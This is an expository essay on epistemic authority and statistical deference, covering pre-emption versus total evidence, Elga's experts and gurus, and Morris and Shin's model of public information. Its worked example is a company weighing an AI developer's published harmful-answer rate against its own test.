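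The idea of pre-emption, that an authority's view replaces a person's own reasons instead of being weighed with them, comes from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. In that theory, an official directive replaces a person's reasons for acting against it. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in 2012 and broadened it, so that an authority's belief replaces all of a person's other reasons on the question, including those that support the same conclusion. Lackey, who rejects this view, explains it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops because the law requires it. The driver may also be in a hurry or afraid of a fine, but doesn't weigh either in deciding to stop. Similarly, someone who learns what an authority believes still has their own evidence but no longer uses it to decide what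 to believe. Zagzebski holds that this is justified when a person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the question out themselves.

On the rival total-evidence view, an authority's belief is further evidence, often very strong, that a person should add to whatever else they know. Lackey holds this view and thinks of experts as advisers. Inverse-variance weighting, which gives the best weight, is a total-evidence rule because both estimates enter the result.

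Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes pre-emption's demand to adopt the authority's view from its demand to replace one's own reasons with the fact that the authority holds that view. A recipient can do one without the other. For example, a recipient whose own evidence is very weak may weigh that evidence alongside the authority's estimate and still end up almost exactly at the authority's figure.

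### The track-record argument

The main argument for pre-emption is also Raz's, and Lackey quotes it at length. He imagines someone who first makes up their own mind and then, when the authority disagrees, gives its answer some extra weight. Sometimes this changes the person's answer and sometimes it doesn't. The argument then runs as follows:

1. On some identifiable range of questions, the authority is wrong less often than the person.
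2. Where the person ends up following the authority, their rate of mistakes equals the authority's.
3. Where the person still contradicts the authority, their rate of mistakes stays at its own, higher level.
4. No other relevant information is available.
5. Therefore, only by always following the authority can the person bring their performance up to its level.

The argument works well for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the authority is right 90% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34% of questions, and the authority will be right in about 79% of those disagreements. A person who always follows the authority is right 90% of the time, while one who sides with themselves in a random half of the disagreements is right only 80% of the time. The third step even understates the risk of siding with oneself, since the person is wrong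 in about 79% of the disagreements, not 30%.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the next colour. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green only about 75% of the time, which makes them right 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the sequence.

The fourth step assumes that the person can't tell when the usual answer is wrong, which is true in both examples. Small departures from this assumption matter. Suppose the person has seen direct evidence on one question in ten and is right on those questions 99% of the time, while the authority is still right 90% of the time. Trusting themselves on those questions and following the authority on the rest raises their accuracy from 90% to about 91%.

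When the two independent sources in the example agree, their answer is right about 95% of the time, but someone who sets their own reasons aside would be only 90% confident in it. Jäger reports a more general version of this argument by Katherine Dormandy, who holds that an authority's belief and a separate good reason often support a conclusion better than the authority's belief alone.

### When the answer is a number

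A rate of harmful answers is a different kind of question, because the recipient can settle on any value between the two estimates. For the company in our example, the argument for adopting the authority's figure fails at the first step, because the developer's estimate is noisier, with a variance of 16 compared with 4 for the company's own.

The argument also fails when the authority is more accurate. Suppose a small firm's test has a variance of 16 and a laboratory's published estimate has a variance of 4. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, adopting the laboratory's figure, as pre-emption requires, gives the firm an expected squared error of 4. Averaging that figure with the firm's own, with the best weight of 0.8 on the laboratory's, reduces the error to 3.2. The third step assumes that a person who doesn't follow the authority can be only as accurate as their own estimate,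 but a weighted average can be more accurate than either source.

Adopting the authority's figure always leaves more error than giving it the best weight, and the table shows how much more. As a proportion of the error under the best weight, the excess equals the authority's variance divided by the recipient's.

| Authority's variance ÷ own variance | Best weight on the authority | Error after adopting its figure (own = 1) | Error at the best weight (own = 1) | Extra error from adopting |
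|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 400% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 1/16 | 0.94 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 6% |
| 1/100 | 0.99 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 1% |

If a patient has only a vague hunch and the doctor has good test results, the patient should end up with almost the same belief whether they weigh the doctor's view or adopt it. The two approaches differ most when the person receiving the authority's view has substantial evidence of their own.

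With unbiased estimates, full adoption is exactly right when the recipient's estimate adds nothing to the authority's. Suppose the small firm tested 84 conversations and gave the results to the laboratory, which pooled them with 252 of its own, for a total of 336. The correlated-error formula gives the laboratory's pooled estimate a weight of 1. If the firm still gave its own test a weight of 0.2, it would count those 84 conversations twice, and its expected squared error would rise from 4 to about 4.5.

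Defenders of pre-emption often have a case like this in mind. Constantin and Grundmann, in a workshop paper also titled *Epistemic Authority*, argue that an authority's belief typically gives a layperson reason to think that it results from a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence. If so, using that evidence again would be a mistake. Jäger doubts that the charge of double counting can be made precise, because an authority's reliance on a reason is different from the reason itself. For the firm's 84 conversations, though, the charge is precise and correct. It applies elsewhere only if the authority had the recipient's evidence. A developer that publishes one figure for thousands of customers will rarely have seen each customer's results.

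### What defenders of pre-emption can reply

A defender of pre-emption can say that the developer was never an authority for this company. In Jäger's account, an authority must be in a substantially better position than the recipient, so a source that is right 80% of the time would not normally count as one for someone who is right 78% of the time. Pre-emption then doesn't apply to this case, so the comparison of 16 with 4 doesn't refute it. This reply is fair, but it makes the choice of authority crucial. If the company picks its authorities by their standing, pre-emption will lead it to discard the better of its two estimates.

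Constantin and Grundmann extend this reply to single questions. In their example, which Jäger discusses, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann agree that the layperson should take their own observation into account. They say the question has left the astronomer's domain, because the layperson now has a method at least as good as the astronomer's. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose authority when the layperson looks up and does see the comet. The reply is also hard to apply, because to know whether a question still falls in the authority's domain, the recipient has to compare the quality of the two sources, which is most of what finding a weight requires.

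Another reply is a good argument against selectively overruling a better source, but not against averaging with it. The reply is that overruling the source now and then helps only if you can tell when it is wrong, and anyone who could tell would not be in a worse position after all. The small firm never knows whether its own estimate or the laboratory's is closer to the truth, but it gains from averaging because independent errors partly cancel.

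Pre-emption is more attractive if the recipient is likely to weigh badly. Lackey, presenting the case for the view, imagines someone who is poor at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. The prejudices that distort this person's own judgement may also distort how they weigh it against the colleague's. For the small firm, weighting gains only 0.8 over adopting the laboratory's figure, and random variation in its weight with a standard deviation of 0.2 would cancel that gain, as it did for the company. If the laboratory's variance were 1 instead of 4, a standard deviation of about 0.06 would be enough to cancel the gain. Adopting the figure is a sensible rule for a recipient that knows it can't weigh consistently. The same reasoning favours ignoring a published figure that is noisier than the recipient's own.

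Critics also raise cases where an authority's claim is absurd. Jäger mentions a trusted doctor who suddenly tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. Zagzebski answers that the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that someone whose own evidence no longer counts has no way to recognise the absurdity. *Preemptive Authority* defends the view by arguing that laypeople can reject some outrageous expert judgments, though not all, and that some outrageous judgments are true. Jäger explains that a layperson might notice that other authorities disagree, that the claim contradicts itself, or that it conflicts with what is known in another field.

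A recipient with its own estimate has a more direct check, which is to compare the two. It loses this check if it simply adopts the published figure. If the developer had published a rate of 60%, the gap from the company's 18% would be more than nine times the standard deviation that the stated errors imply. At least one of the two estimates would then be much worse than its standard error suggests, and the company would need to find out which, rather than give the published rate its usual weight of 0.2 and settle on 26.4%.

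Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes a rule between the two views. He writes about AI systems that outperform human experts, but his rule carries over to other sources. A user should defer unless the question lies outside the source's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the source plausibly did not consider. Lange calls this a total-evidence account, although the user simply defers when none of the four conditions holds. The company in our example meets at least the last condition, since the developer has not seen the company's test. Under the rule, the company should therefore withhold or revisit its deference, but the rule does not specify how far the company should still move towards the developer's figure.

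### Treating another person's probability as your own

Formal work on deference makes the role of shared evidence explicit. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines what it means to treat someone as an expert. Let P be your own probabilities and P′ the probabilities that an adviser might have. You treat the adviser as an expert if, for any claim H,

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

If you treat a weather forecaster this way, then on learning that she gives rain a 60% chance, you give it 60% too. This means trusting both her information and her judgement. Elga points out that you shouldn't do so if you know something relevant that she doesn't. Suppose her probability for rain is 5%, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should then ask what she would think if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom you treat this way a guru:

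P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

Here X is your extra information. If the forecaster would raise her probability to 50% on hearing about the clouds, yours should be 50%.

The two formulas give the company very different estimates. Treating the developer as an expert means adopting 10%. Treating it as a guru means asking what the developer would estimate if it also knew that the company's test gave 18% with a standard error of 2 points. If the developer combined the two results correctly, it would arrive at 16.4%, the same figure the company gets by weighting them itself. Deferring to an authority that has all the evidence therefore gives the same estimate as weighing its view. A published figure doesn't include evidence its author never saw, so the recipient has to add it afterwards.

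Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely appropriate, even to gurus. If a forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, you would conclude that something had gone wrong with her. You should also have some doubt about your ability to pick good advisers, and that doubt is enough reason to weigh an adviser's view rather than adopt it. Suppose you are 70% sure that you should adopt a forecaster's probability and would otherwise keep your own. If hers is 90%, yours is 40%, and her answer doesn't change how much you trust her, your new probability should be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%.

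The expert formula also fails if the adviser is unsure of her own probabilities. If H is the claim that she has exactly the probabilities P′, the left side is 1 and the right side is less than 1. *Deference and Delegation* suggests the looser standard of deferring to someone when you would prefer them to make decisions for you. By this standard, the company should not let a developer that knows only the published figure make its decisions, because the company's own estimate is more accurate.

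### Disagreement with an equal

Elga also asks what to do when you disagree with someone you consider an equally good judge of the question. His example is two friends who study the same statistics on whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s and reach opposite conclusions. He argues that each should give the other's assessment the same weight as their own. Otherwise, you could conclude that you were the better judge just by noting your disagreements and supposing that your friend made most of the mistakes.

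Elga acknowledges that this equal-weight view seems to have unwelcome consequences, such as requiring people to suspend judgement on almost every controversial issue and requiring someone with 99 peers to give their own careful assessment a weight of only one hundredth. In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Kelly (2010) rejects the view because it ignores the difference between a peer who has evaluated the evidence correctly and one who has not. He argues that a person's response should depend on the original evidence as well as on what others think of it.

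The company can accept the equal-weight view without settling on 14%, because it has reason to think its own test is more precise. It can cite the size of its test and the similarity of its prompts to what customers type, but under Elga's argument it can't treat the 8-point gap itself as evidence that the developer got it wrong.

### Standing and argument

A well-known geologist's bare assertion about rocks deserves more belief than a stranger's. If both then set out complete arguments, and the listener can follow and check them, most of the geologist's advantage disappears. An expert's belief is a sign of the truth because experts tend to respond to evidence. Someone who has all of that evidence and can evaluate it learns nothing more from who holds the belief:

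P(claim is true | argument, standing) = P(claim is true | argument)

The argument behind the developer's 10% consists of the prompts, the model's answers and the grades. If the company had these, it could pick out the prompts that resemble its customers' and count the harmful answers itself. It would then matter little whether a famous laboratory or a student had run the tests, if the records were honest.

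In practice, readers usually still rely partly on a researcher's standing, because an experienced researcher is more likely to know of contrary evidence that the argument leaves out, and because some steps rest on judgement that readers can't check. A company that sees only the 10% and a short description of the method has to rely on standing for much more.

Recipients also tend to assess an authority's standing quickly, from a small part of the available evidence, because a full investigation would take too much work. This is reasonable as long as they can revise the assessment later. The company should therefore record the two estimates, the weight and the reason for the weight separately. If it later learns that the developer's variance is 40 rather than 16, it can lower the weight from 0.2 to 0.09, which moves its final estimate from 16.4% to 17.3%. It could not make this correction if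 it had adopted the developer's 10% and discarded its own result.

### Believing a figure and complying with it

Adopting an authority's view in place of your own makes more sense when deciding what to do than when deciding what to believe. Two parties who take a dispute to an arbitrator want to end it, and the ruling can do that only if both treat it as final. If each gave the ruling a weight of 0.2 and their own opinion 0.8, they would still be in dispute. Even a mistaken ruling can bind them and so end the dispute, but someone who believes a mistaken figure gets no such benefit.

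Jäger cites Benjamin McMyler's observation that people can obey a practical authority without trusting it to command the right action, but can't believe an authority on a question of fact without trusting it for the truth. *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) accepts that authorities give pre-emptive reasons for belief, but argues that Zagzebski's attempt to justify belief on authority by analogy with Raz's account fails because she overlooks important differences between the two kinds of authority.

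People often have to adopt an official figure for one purpose but can weigh it against other evidence for another. For example, a contract may tie a bank's payments to the official inflation index. The bank then has to pay what the index implies, even if its economists think the index is too low, but it can use its own estimate to plan for next year. Similarly, a customer may require the company to state the developer's published rate of 10% in its product documents. The company should do so and attribute the figure to the developer, but it should use 16.4% when deciding how many safeguards the product needs.

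The company needs to record these uses separately, or an analyst may later mistake the 10% in its documents for the company's own estimate.

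## Recipients who want to agree with one another

Some recipients want to agree with one another as well as to be accurate. A fund manager whose inflation forecast differs from every rival's takes a career risk even if the forecast is sensible, and a shop that raises its prices well ahead of its competitors loses customers. A published figure that everyone has read helps these recipients guess what the others will do, so each has a good reason to give it more weight than is best for accuracy. When they all do so, they can end up less accurate than if the authority had published nothing.

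*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) presents this argument in a short model and began a long dispute about how much central banks should publish. Morris and Shin took the idea from John Maynard Keynes, who compared financial markets to a beauty contest because traders try to forecast one another's forecasts instead of the asset's value.

### The payoff and the weight it leads to

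Suppose many companies sell almost identical products built on the developer's model, so that the true rate of harmful answers, θ, is the same for all of them. Each has run its own test, with a standard error of 2 points, and all have read the developer's report, with a standard error of 4. Each must now adopt a rate to plan around. Morris and Shin's payoff for company i, which adopts the rate a_i, is

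payoff = −(1 − r)·(a_i − θ)² − r·(L_i − L̄)

L_i is the average squared distance between this company's rate and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of L_i over all companies. The coordination motive, r, lies between 0 and 1. At r = 0 the company cares only about accuracy, while at r = 0.75 matching the others counts three times as much as accuracy.

Subtracting L̄ means that a company gains from matching only if it is closer to the rest than the average company is, so its gain is offset by losses to others. Added up over all companies, the matching terms cancel and only the squared errors remain, which is why Morris and Shin judge publication by the average squared error alone.

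They write α for the precision of the published figure and β for the precision of each recipient's own estimate. Here α is 1/16 and β is 1/4, so α/β is 1/4. All errors are independent, and nobody has a prior view of the true rate. Given what it knows, a company does best to adopt

a_i = (1 − r)·(the θ it expects) + r·(the average adopted rate it expects)

The average adopted rate depends on how much weight the other companies give to the developer's figure. Call that weight w. Because there are many companies, the errors in their own tests cancel in the average, which leaves w·y + (1 − w)·θ. Putting this into the best reply, the company should itself give the developer's figure a weight of

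w* + r·w·(1 − w*)

This is above the best weight, w*, whenever the others give the figure any weight and r is above 0. In equilibrium, where no company gains by changing its weight while the others keep theirs, everyone's weight is the same. Setting the expression equal to w and solving gives

w = α / (α + β(1 − r))

The best weight on the published estimate is α/(α + β(1 − r)). Wanting to agree therefore has the same effect as multiplying the precision of one's own estimate by 1 − r. At r = 0.75, each company treats its 336 test conversations as if they were 84. Since the developer's figure is also worth 84 conversations, each company gives it a weight of 0.5.

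### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Well-informed companies do this even though they all know how noisy the developer's figure is, because of what each company can work out about the others.

The company whose own test gave 18% combines this with the developer's 10% and believes that the true rate is 16.4%. It can't see the other companies' tests, but it expects them to average out at the true rate, so its best guess of that average is also 16.4%. It knows that the others have all seen the developer's 10%, so it expects their average belief to be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 16.4%, or about 15.1%, which is closer to the developer's figure than its own belief is. By the same reasoning, it expects the others, on average, to estimate the average belief at about 14.1%. Each further step moves the answer a fifth of the remaining distance to 10%, because every company knows the developer's figure but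 only this company knows its own test result.

Morris and Shin show that the equilibrium rate is a weighted sum of all these layers. With r = 0.75, the company gives a weight of 0.25 to its own belief of 16.4%, about 0.19 to the 15.1%, about 0.14 to the 14.1%, and so on, for a total of 14%.

The companies could also reach this point by adjusting to one another. If they all started at the best weight of 0.2, each would do better with 0.32. Once they had all moved to 0.32, each would prefer 0.39, then 0.44, and so on until they settled at 0.5.

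This can happen without anyone making a mistake. The company still believes that the true rate is 16.4%, but it adopts 14% because of what it expects the others to adopt. All the companies would be better off if everyone used a weight of 0.2, since the matching terms would still cancel and the expected squared error would fall from 5 to 3.2. But a company that moved to 0.2 alone would do worse. It would reduce its expected squared error by 1.8, which counts for a quarter, and add 3 to its average squared distance from the others, which counts for three quarters.

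### When publication makes everyone less accurate

| Coordination motive (r) | Weight on the published figure | Rate adopted after an own test of 18% | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 16.4% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 15.3% | 3.6 |
| 0.625 | 0.40 | 14.8% | 4.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 14.0% | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 12.3% | 8.5 |

If the developer published nothing, each company would adopt its own test result, with an expected squared error of 4. Publishing the figure reduces this error when r is below 0.625 and increases it when r is higher, for example to 5 at r = 0.75.

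The threshold is where the equilibrium weight reaches 0.4, which is the break-even weight, twice the best weight. The same holds for any pair of precisions. The equilibrium weight is above break-even when

α / (α + β(1 − r)) > 2α / (α + β)

Dividing by α and multiplying out gives α + β > 2α + 2β(1 − r), which simplifies to

α < β(2r − 1)

In Morris and Shin's model, this is the condition for publication to do more harm than silence. It can hold only if r is above one half and the published figure is noisier than the recipients' own estimates, since 2r − 1 is always below 1. The model also explains why sensible recipients would knowingly give the figure more than the break-even weight.

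Publishing an estimate always helps recipients who have none of their own. The better informed recipients already are, the more precise a published estimate has to be to help them. Morris and Shin thought that officials already faced this problem with early economic statistics. Australia, for example, moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly figures seemed to be making financial prices too volatile.

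### Svensson's objection

Many readers took the model as a warning against openness, and *The Economist* reported it under the headline "It's not always good to talk". Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model in fact favours publication. He asked what happens when an authority that already publishes a figure makes it slightly more precise. In the model, this lowers welfare only if

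α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side is zero when r is 0.5 or 1 and has a maximum of 1/8 at r = 0.75. A small improvement can therefore do harm only if the published figure has more than eight times the error variance of the recipients' own estimates, or about 2.8 times the standard error. The threshold is higher for other values of r. At r = 5/8 or 7/8, for example, it is 10⅔ times the recipients' own variance.

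Svensson considered such ratios extremely unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any private forecaster. He cited Romer and Romer's 2000 finding that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. He considered even equal precision a cautious assumption, and at equal precision publishing is better than staying silent for every value of r.

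The developer's figure has four times the variance of the companies' own tests, so its precision is 1/4 of theirs. At r = 0.75, Svensson's condition for harm fails because 1/4 is more than 1/8, but Morris and Shin's condition for silence to be better holds because 1/4 is less than 1/2. Both results can be right because the conditions concern different questions, as the companies' accuracy at different levels of published noise shows.

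| Standard error of the published figure | Published variance ÷ own variance | Weight at r = 0.75 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figure published | – | 0 | 4.0 |
| 8 points | 16 | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| 5.7 points | 8 | 0.33 | 5.3 |
| 4 points | 4 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 2.8 points | 2 | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| 2 points | 1 | 0.80 | 2.7 |

Making the figure more precise reduces its noise but also leads recipients to rely on it more. While the figure is very noisy, the extra reliance does more harm than the lower noise does good, so the companies' expected squared error rises from 4 to a peak of about 5.3. Further improvements reduce that error, but it doesn't return to 4 until the standard error is down to 2.8 points. The developer's standard error, 4 points, is between those two levels. Reducing it to 3.8 points would lower the companies' expected squared error from 5 to about 4.9, while publishing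 nothing would lower it to 4.

In this model, an authority that can't get below 4 points would therefore do best to publish nothing. Morris and Shin likewise concluded that when there is a limit to how precise a figure can be, the authority should publish either the best figure it can produce or none.

Svensson replies that complete silence is rarely possible, because some public information always exists. Even one poor public figure can be enough to reverse the case for silence. Suppose a trade survey with a standard error of 8 points is already public when the developer decides whether to publish, and its errors are independent of all the others. If the developer stays silent, the companies over-rely on the survey and have an expected squared error of 5.1. If the developer publishes, they can combine the two public figures, and the expected squared error falls to about 4.7.

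His point about resources depends more on the subject. A central bank has good reason to know more than a commercial bank about national inflation, but Morris and Shin doubted that it was a better judge of the right level of share prices. An authority is most likely to be the noisier source where recipients have direct evidence that it lacks. On other subjects, outsiders have almost nothing to contribute. Woodford (2009), in *Comment on "Interest Rate Signals and Central Bank Transparency"*, gives the example of how a central bank makes its own decisions. Recipients have little or no private evidence about this to neglect, and he considers it the more important subject for central banks to be open about.

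### The reply and the case of shared errors

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*. But they noted that publishing a figure is better than not publishing it only if its precision is at least β(2r − 1), a threshold that can be high. At r = 0.95, for instance, the figure must be at least 90% as precise as the recipients' own estimates. They concluded that whether a particular figure is precise enough is an empirical question whose answer depends on the context.

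They also questioned the assumption of independent errors, which fails if people share a mistaken conventional wisdom. In their example, two recipients each have an estimate with a variance of 0.5, half of which comes from an error they share. The central bank has two sources, each with a variance of 1, and only one of them contains the shared error. The bank can publish its best estimate from both sources, which has a variance of 0.5, or it can publish the independent source alone, which has twice that variance. With r = 0.5, the recipients' expected squared error is lower if the bank publishes the independent source alone (0.347) than if it publishes its best estimate (0.389).

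The example is a weak argument for silence, because the error would be 0.5 if nothing were published. The wish to agree also has little effect on the errors. Recipients without that wish would have errors of 0.375 and 0.333 under the two policies, so it adds only about 0.014 to each. Almost all of the difference between the policies comes from the shared error.

Svensson replied in a footnote that the central bank's first source should contain only half as much of the shared error, which is how much it would contain if the bank collected and averaged the recipients' own estimates. The bank's best estimate would then have a variance of 0.2. The recipients would adopt it outright, and publishing it would clearly help them. Morris and colleagues called the right amount of shared error "open to debate" and asked for more systematic research.

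James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, agreed that the reply had conceded Svensson's case, but they revived the argument for silence on other grounds. A central bank can act on its information as well as publish it. Suppose firms are trying to respond to an economic shock, and the central bank's estimate of the shock has a variance of 16 while each firm's has a variance of 4. In James and Lawler's version of the model, the bank does best to offset one fifth of its estimate of the shock and publish nothing. Each firm then puts a weight of 0.8 on its own estimate. Together, the bank's policy and the firms' actions give all the evidence its best weights, so the expected squared error is 3.2 whatever the value of r.

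Publishing the bank's estimate as well would only bring back the firms' over-reliance on it. This result holds only if the bank can adjust its policy without penalty and is committed to a rule everyone knows, and if no other public information exists. An authority that only measures and publishes cannot adjust policy instead.

All these calculations also assume that the precision of recipients' own estimates is fixed. When recipients can choose how much to find out, the case against publication becomes stronger in some models and weaker in others. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) finds that public information can then do harm even when r is below one half. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (Ui, 2022), however, finds that an authority unsure of recipients' costs always improves the worst case by publishing more.

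### When agreement is worth something in itself

Morris and Shin's measure of welfare does not count agreement as a benefit, because one company's gain from matching the others is another's loss. Woodford objects that this measure is unlikely to reflect what the people in the model want. If agreement benefits the group as well as its members, publication can be worthwhile even though it makes everyone less accurate.

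If matching is no longer a contest in the running example, L̄ disappears from the payoff and every company gains when they all move closer together. Each company still behaves in the same way because it can't affect the average on its own, so at r = 0.75 it still gives the published estimate a weight of 0.5. Publication still raises the expected squared error from 4 to 5, but it also reduces the average squared distance between two companies' rates from 8 to 2. With the companies' own weights of 0.25 on error and 0.75 on distance, the expected loss falls from 7 to 2.75.

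On this measure the companies rely on the developer too little, because each ignores the benefit that the others get when it moves closer to them. The loss would be lowest at a weight of about 0.64. In this example, publication is worthwhile if the group values agreement at least about 6% as much as each company does.

Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, turned this observation into a general method. They compare how strongly recipients want to coordinate with how strongly they would have to want it for the group to make the best use of its information, given that members can't share their private evidence. In Morris and Shin's model the first quantity is r and the second is zero, so any wish to agree is excessive, and public information can do harm.

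In other settings the wish to agree is too weak. Angeletos and Pavan describe firms that invest in a new sector where each firm's return rises with total investment. The firms pay close attention to public news, which makes investment more volatile. But each firm ignores the benefit its investment brings to the others, and the group would do best if firms wanted to coordinate twice as strongly as they do. More precise public information therefore always helps. Angeletos and Pavan draw a similar lesson from models in which firms set prices and differences between prices are themselves wasteful. Other economists had found publication beneficial in such models, which seemed to contradict Morris and Shin. Recipients behave in much the same way as in Morris and Shin's model, but the conclusions differ because agreement is worth more to the group.

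Even when agreement counts, publication can do harm if some recipients want to match others who don't want to match them. Murayama (2025), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, gives an example with three people. Bob and Carol care a great deal about matching each other, and Ann cares somewhat about matching Bob. Suppose the published figure has a standard error of 6 points and each person's own estimate has one of 2, so that the best weight on the figure is 0.1. If Bob and Carol each put 0.95 of their concern on matching the other, they give the figure a weight of about 0.69. Ann, who puts 0.3 of hers on matching Bob, gives it about 0.29 as a compromise between matching him and staying close to the truth. Publication raises her expected loss from 5.2 to about 6.0.

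Bob and Carol gain more than Ann loses, so publication harms the group as a whole only if many people are in Ann's position and few are in theirs. Murayama compares this structure to markets where a small, closely connected group of dealers trades with many outsiders. If everyone cares equally about matching others, publication always helps on this measure.

### Which recipients have such a motive

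The model fits best where people compete to be close to the crowd and their closeness benefits nobody else. Fund managers may be in this position. Clients may stay with a manager who is wrong along with everyone else but leave one who is wrong alone, even though clients as a group gain only from accurate forecasts. The managers could then all give too much weight to a noisy central bank forecast. The value of r for such people is hard to measure and may change. Morris and Shin cite Paul Krugman's 2001 suggestion that firms making investment decisions were beginning to behave like financial investors, which would mean r had risen.

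Being judged against peers can also make people want to differ. If a prize goes only to the best forecaster, for example, giving the same answer as everyone else gains little. Morris and Shin show that people who want to differ rely too much on their own estimates. If their wish to differ were as strong as the wish to agree in the example, they would give the published figure a relative weight of 0.125, below the best weight of 0.2.

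Firms often want to keep their prices close to those of their competitors, suppliers or distributors. In Angeletos and Pavan's analysis of markets with many small firms, shared information raises total profits when the firms compete on price, but not always when they compete on quantity. These results don't show whether customers benefit.

Regulators in neighbouring countries may also want to reach the same figure, so that a company operating in several of them faces one standard. Because this agreement benefits others, giving the published estimate more than the best weight may be justified even if it makes the regulators' figures somewhat less accurate. But the model assumes that recipients can't talk to one another, and regulators usually can. Recipients who can share their evidence don't need a noisy publication to agree. If five regulators each had an independent estimate with a variance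 of 4, they could pool their estimates and combine the result with a published figure whose variance is 16. They would all have the same figure, with a variance of about 0.76, compared with 0.8 without the published figure.

Many recipients have no reason to match anyone. A company deciding how many safeguards its product needs gains nothing from being wrong by the same amount as its competitors, unless customers or courts will judge it by what the others did. To check whether it has a reason to match them, the company can imagine that it alone knows the true rate. If it would still want to move its figure towards the rates other companies had adopted, r is above zero. Otherwise r is zero, and the right weight on the developer's figure is still 0.2, even if every other company has settled on 14%.

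## How a published figure changes what recipients find out for themselves

So far, every company in the example has tested 336 conversations whether or not the developer publishes anything. A company that can read a figure for free may test less, or it may copy what other companies have done and ignore its own result. Either can leave it less accurate than if the developer had published nothing, even if it weights the developer's figure correctly. Publication can also improve each company's estimate but make the average of many companies' estimates worse, because all the estimates then contain the same error.

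### Less testing

The developer's figure is as informative as 84 of a company's own test conversations. A company that reads it can therefore drop 84 of its 336 conversations, a quarter of its test, and be exactly as accurate as with the full test alone. If it drops more, it will be less accurate than if it had run the full test and never seen the developer's report.

| Conversations the company tests | Variance of its own estimate | Best weight on the developer | Variance of the combined estimate |
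|---|---|---|---|
| 336 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| 252 | 5.3 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 168 | 8.0 | 0.33 | 5.3 |
| 84 | 16.0 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 16.0 |

The company uses the best weight in every row, but no weight can replace evidence that it didn't collect.

Economists call this effect crowding out. In 2014, Colombo, Femminis and Pavan built a general model of it in which the precision of the published figure is fixed in advance. Each recipient chooses how precise an estimate of its own to buy, then they all see their figures and act. Recipients buy precision until a little more would cost more than it is worth. A free published figure makes extra precision worth less, so they buy less.

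Take a company that cares only about accuracy and pays the same price for every conversation. As before, α is the precision of the published figure and β that of the company's own test. If a unit of precision costs c, the company wants to minimize

1/(α + β) + c·β

The minimum is at α + β = 1/√c, so the total precision the company wants depends only on the price, and each unit the developer supplies replaces one the company would have bought. A company that would choose 336 conversations without the developer's report will choose 252 with it, and its variance will be 4 either way. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* shows that more public information also leaves the total unchanged when the cost depends on how much a test reduces uncertainty, provided recipients don't care what others do.

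The company still gains, because it saves the cost of 84 conversations. At the price per conversation that makes 336 the right number, that saving is worth 1 unit of squared error, whereas keeping the full test would reduce squared error by only 0.8.

Accuracy can fall a long way if a company must choose between a full test and none. Suppose an outside laboratory charges a fixed fee for the full test and offers nothing smaller. Without the developer's figure, the company has no other evidence, so it pays for the test and gets an expected squared error of 4. With the figure, the test would reduce its expected squared error from 16 to 3.2, so the company will skip the test if the fee outweighs that reduction of 12.8. Its error is then 16 instead of 4. Skipping the test may be sensible for the company, but anyone who relies on its estimate gets a much less accurate one.

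### What decides how much testing is lost

A wish to match other recipients makes crowding out stronger, because a figure that everyone has read helps with matching and a private test helps less. In Morris and Shin's model with a constant price per conversation, each company's own precision is

β = 1/√c − α/(1 − r)

where r is the coordination motive. At r = 0.5, publication makes each company drop 168 conversations instead of 84, and the expected squared error rises from 4 to 6. At r = 0.75, the companies stop testing altogether and adopt the developer's 10%, with an expected squared error of 16. If their tests had stayed the same size, the errors would have been only 3.6 and 5.

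Colombo and Femminis nevertheless found in 2008 that publication always raises welfare in this model if each unit of precision costs the same. Their measure of welfare subtracts the cost of testing. At r = 0.75, squared error has a weight of one quarter, so the extra 12 lowers welfare by 3 units, while each company saves 4 units on testing. The saving outweighs the loss because the companies were testing more than was good for them as a group. Part of each company's benefit from testing was being closer to the crowd than its rivals, which came at their expense.

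In *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, Ui (2014) showed that the result depends on the price of precision being constant. If each further unit of precision costs more than the last, a company that cuts its test drops the most expensive units first, and the remaining units soon become cheap enough to be worth keeping. Suppose the price of one more conversation rises in proportion to the number already tested. A company with no wish to match others would then cut its test from 336 to about 282 conversations, and its combined variance would fall from 4 to about 3.7.

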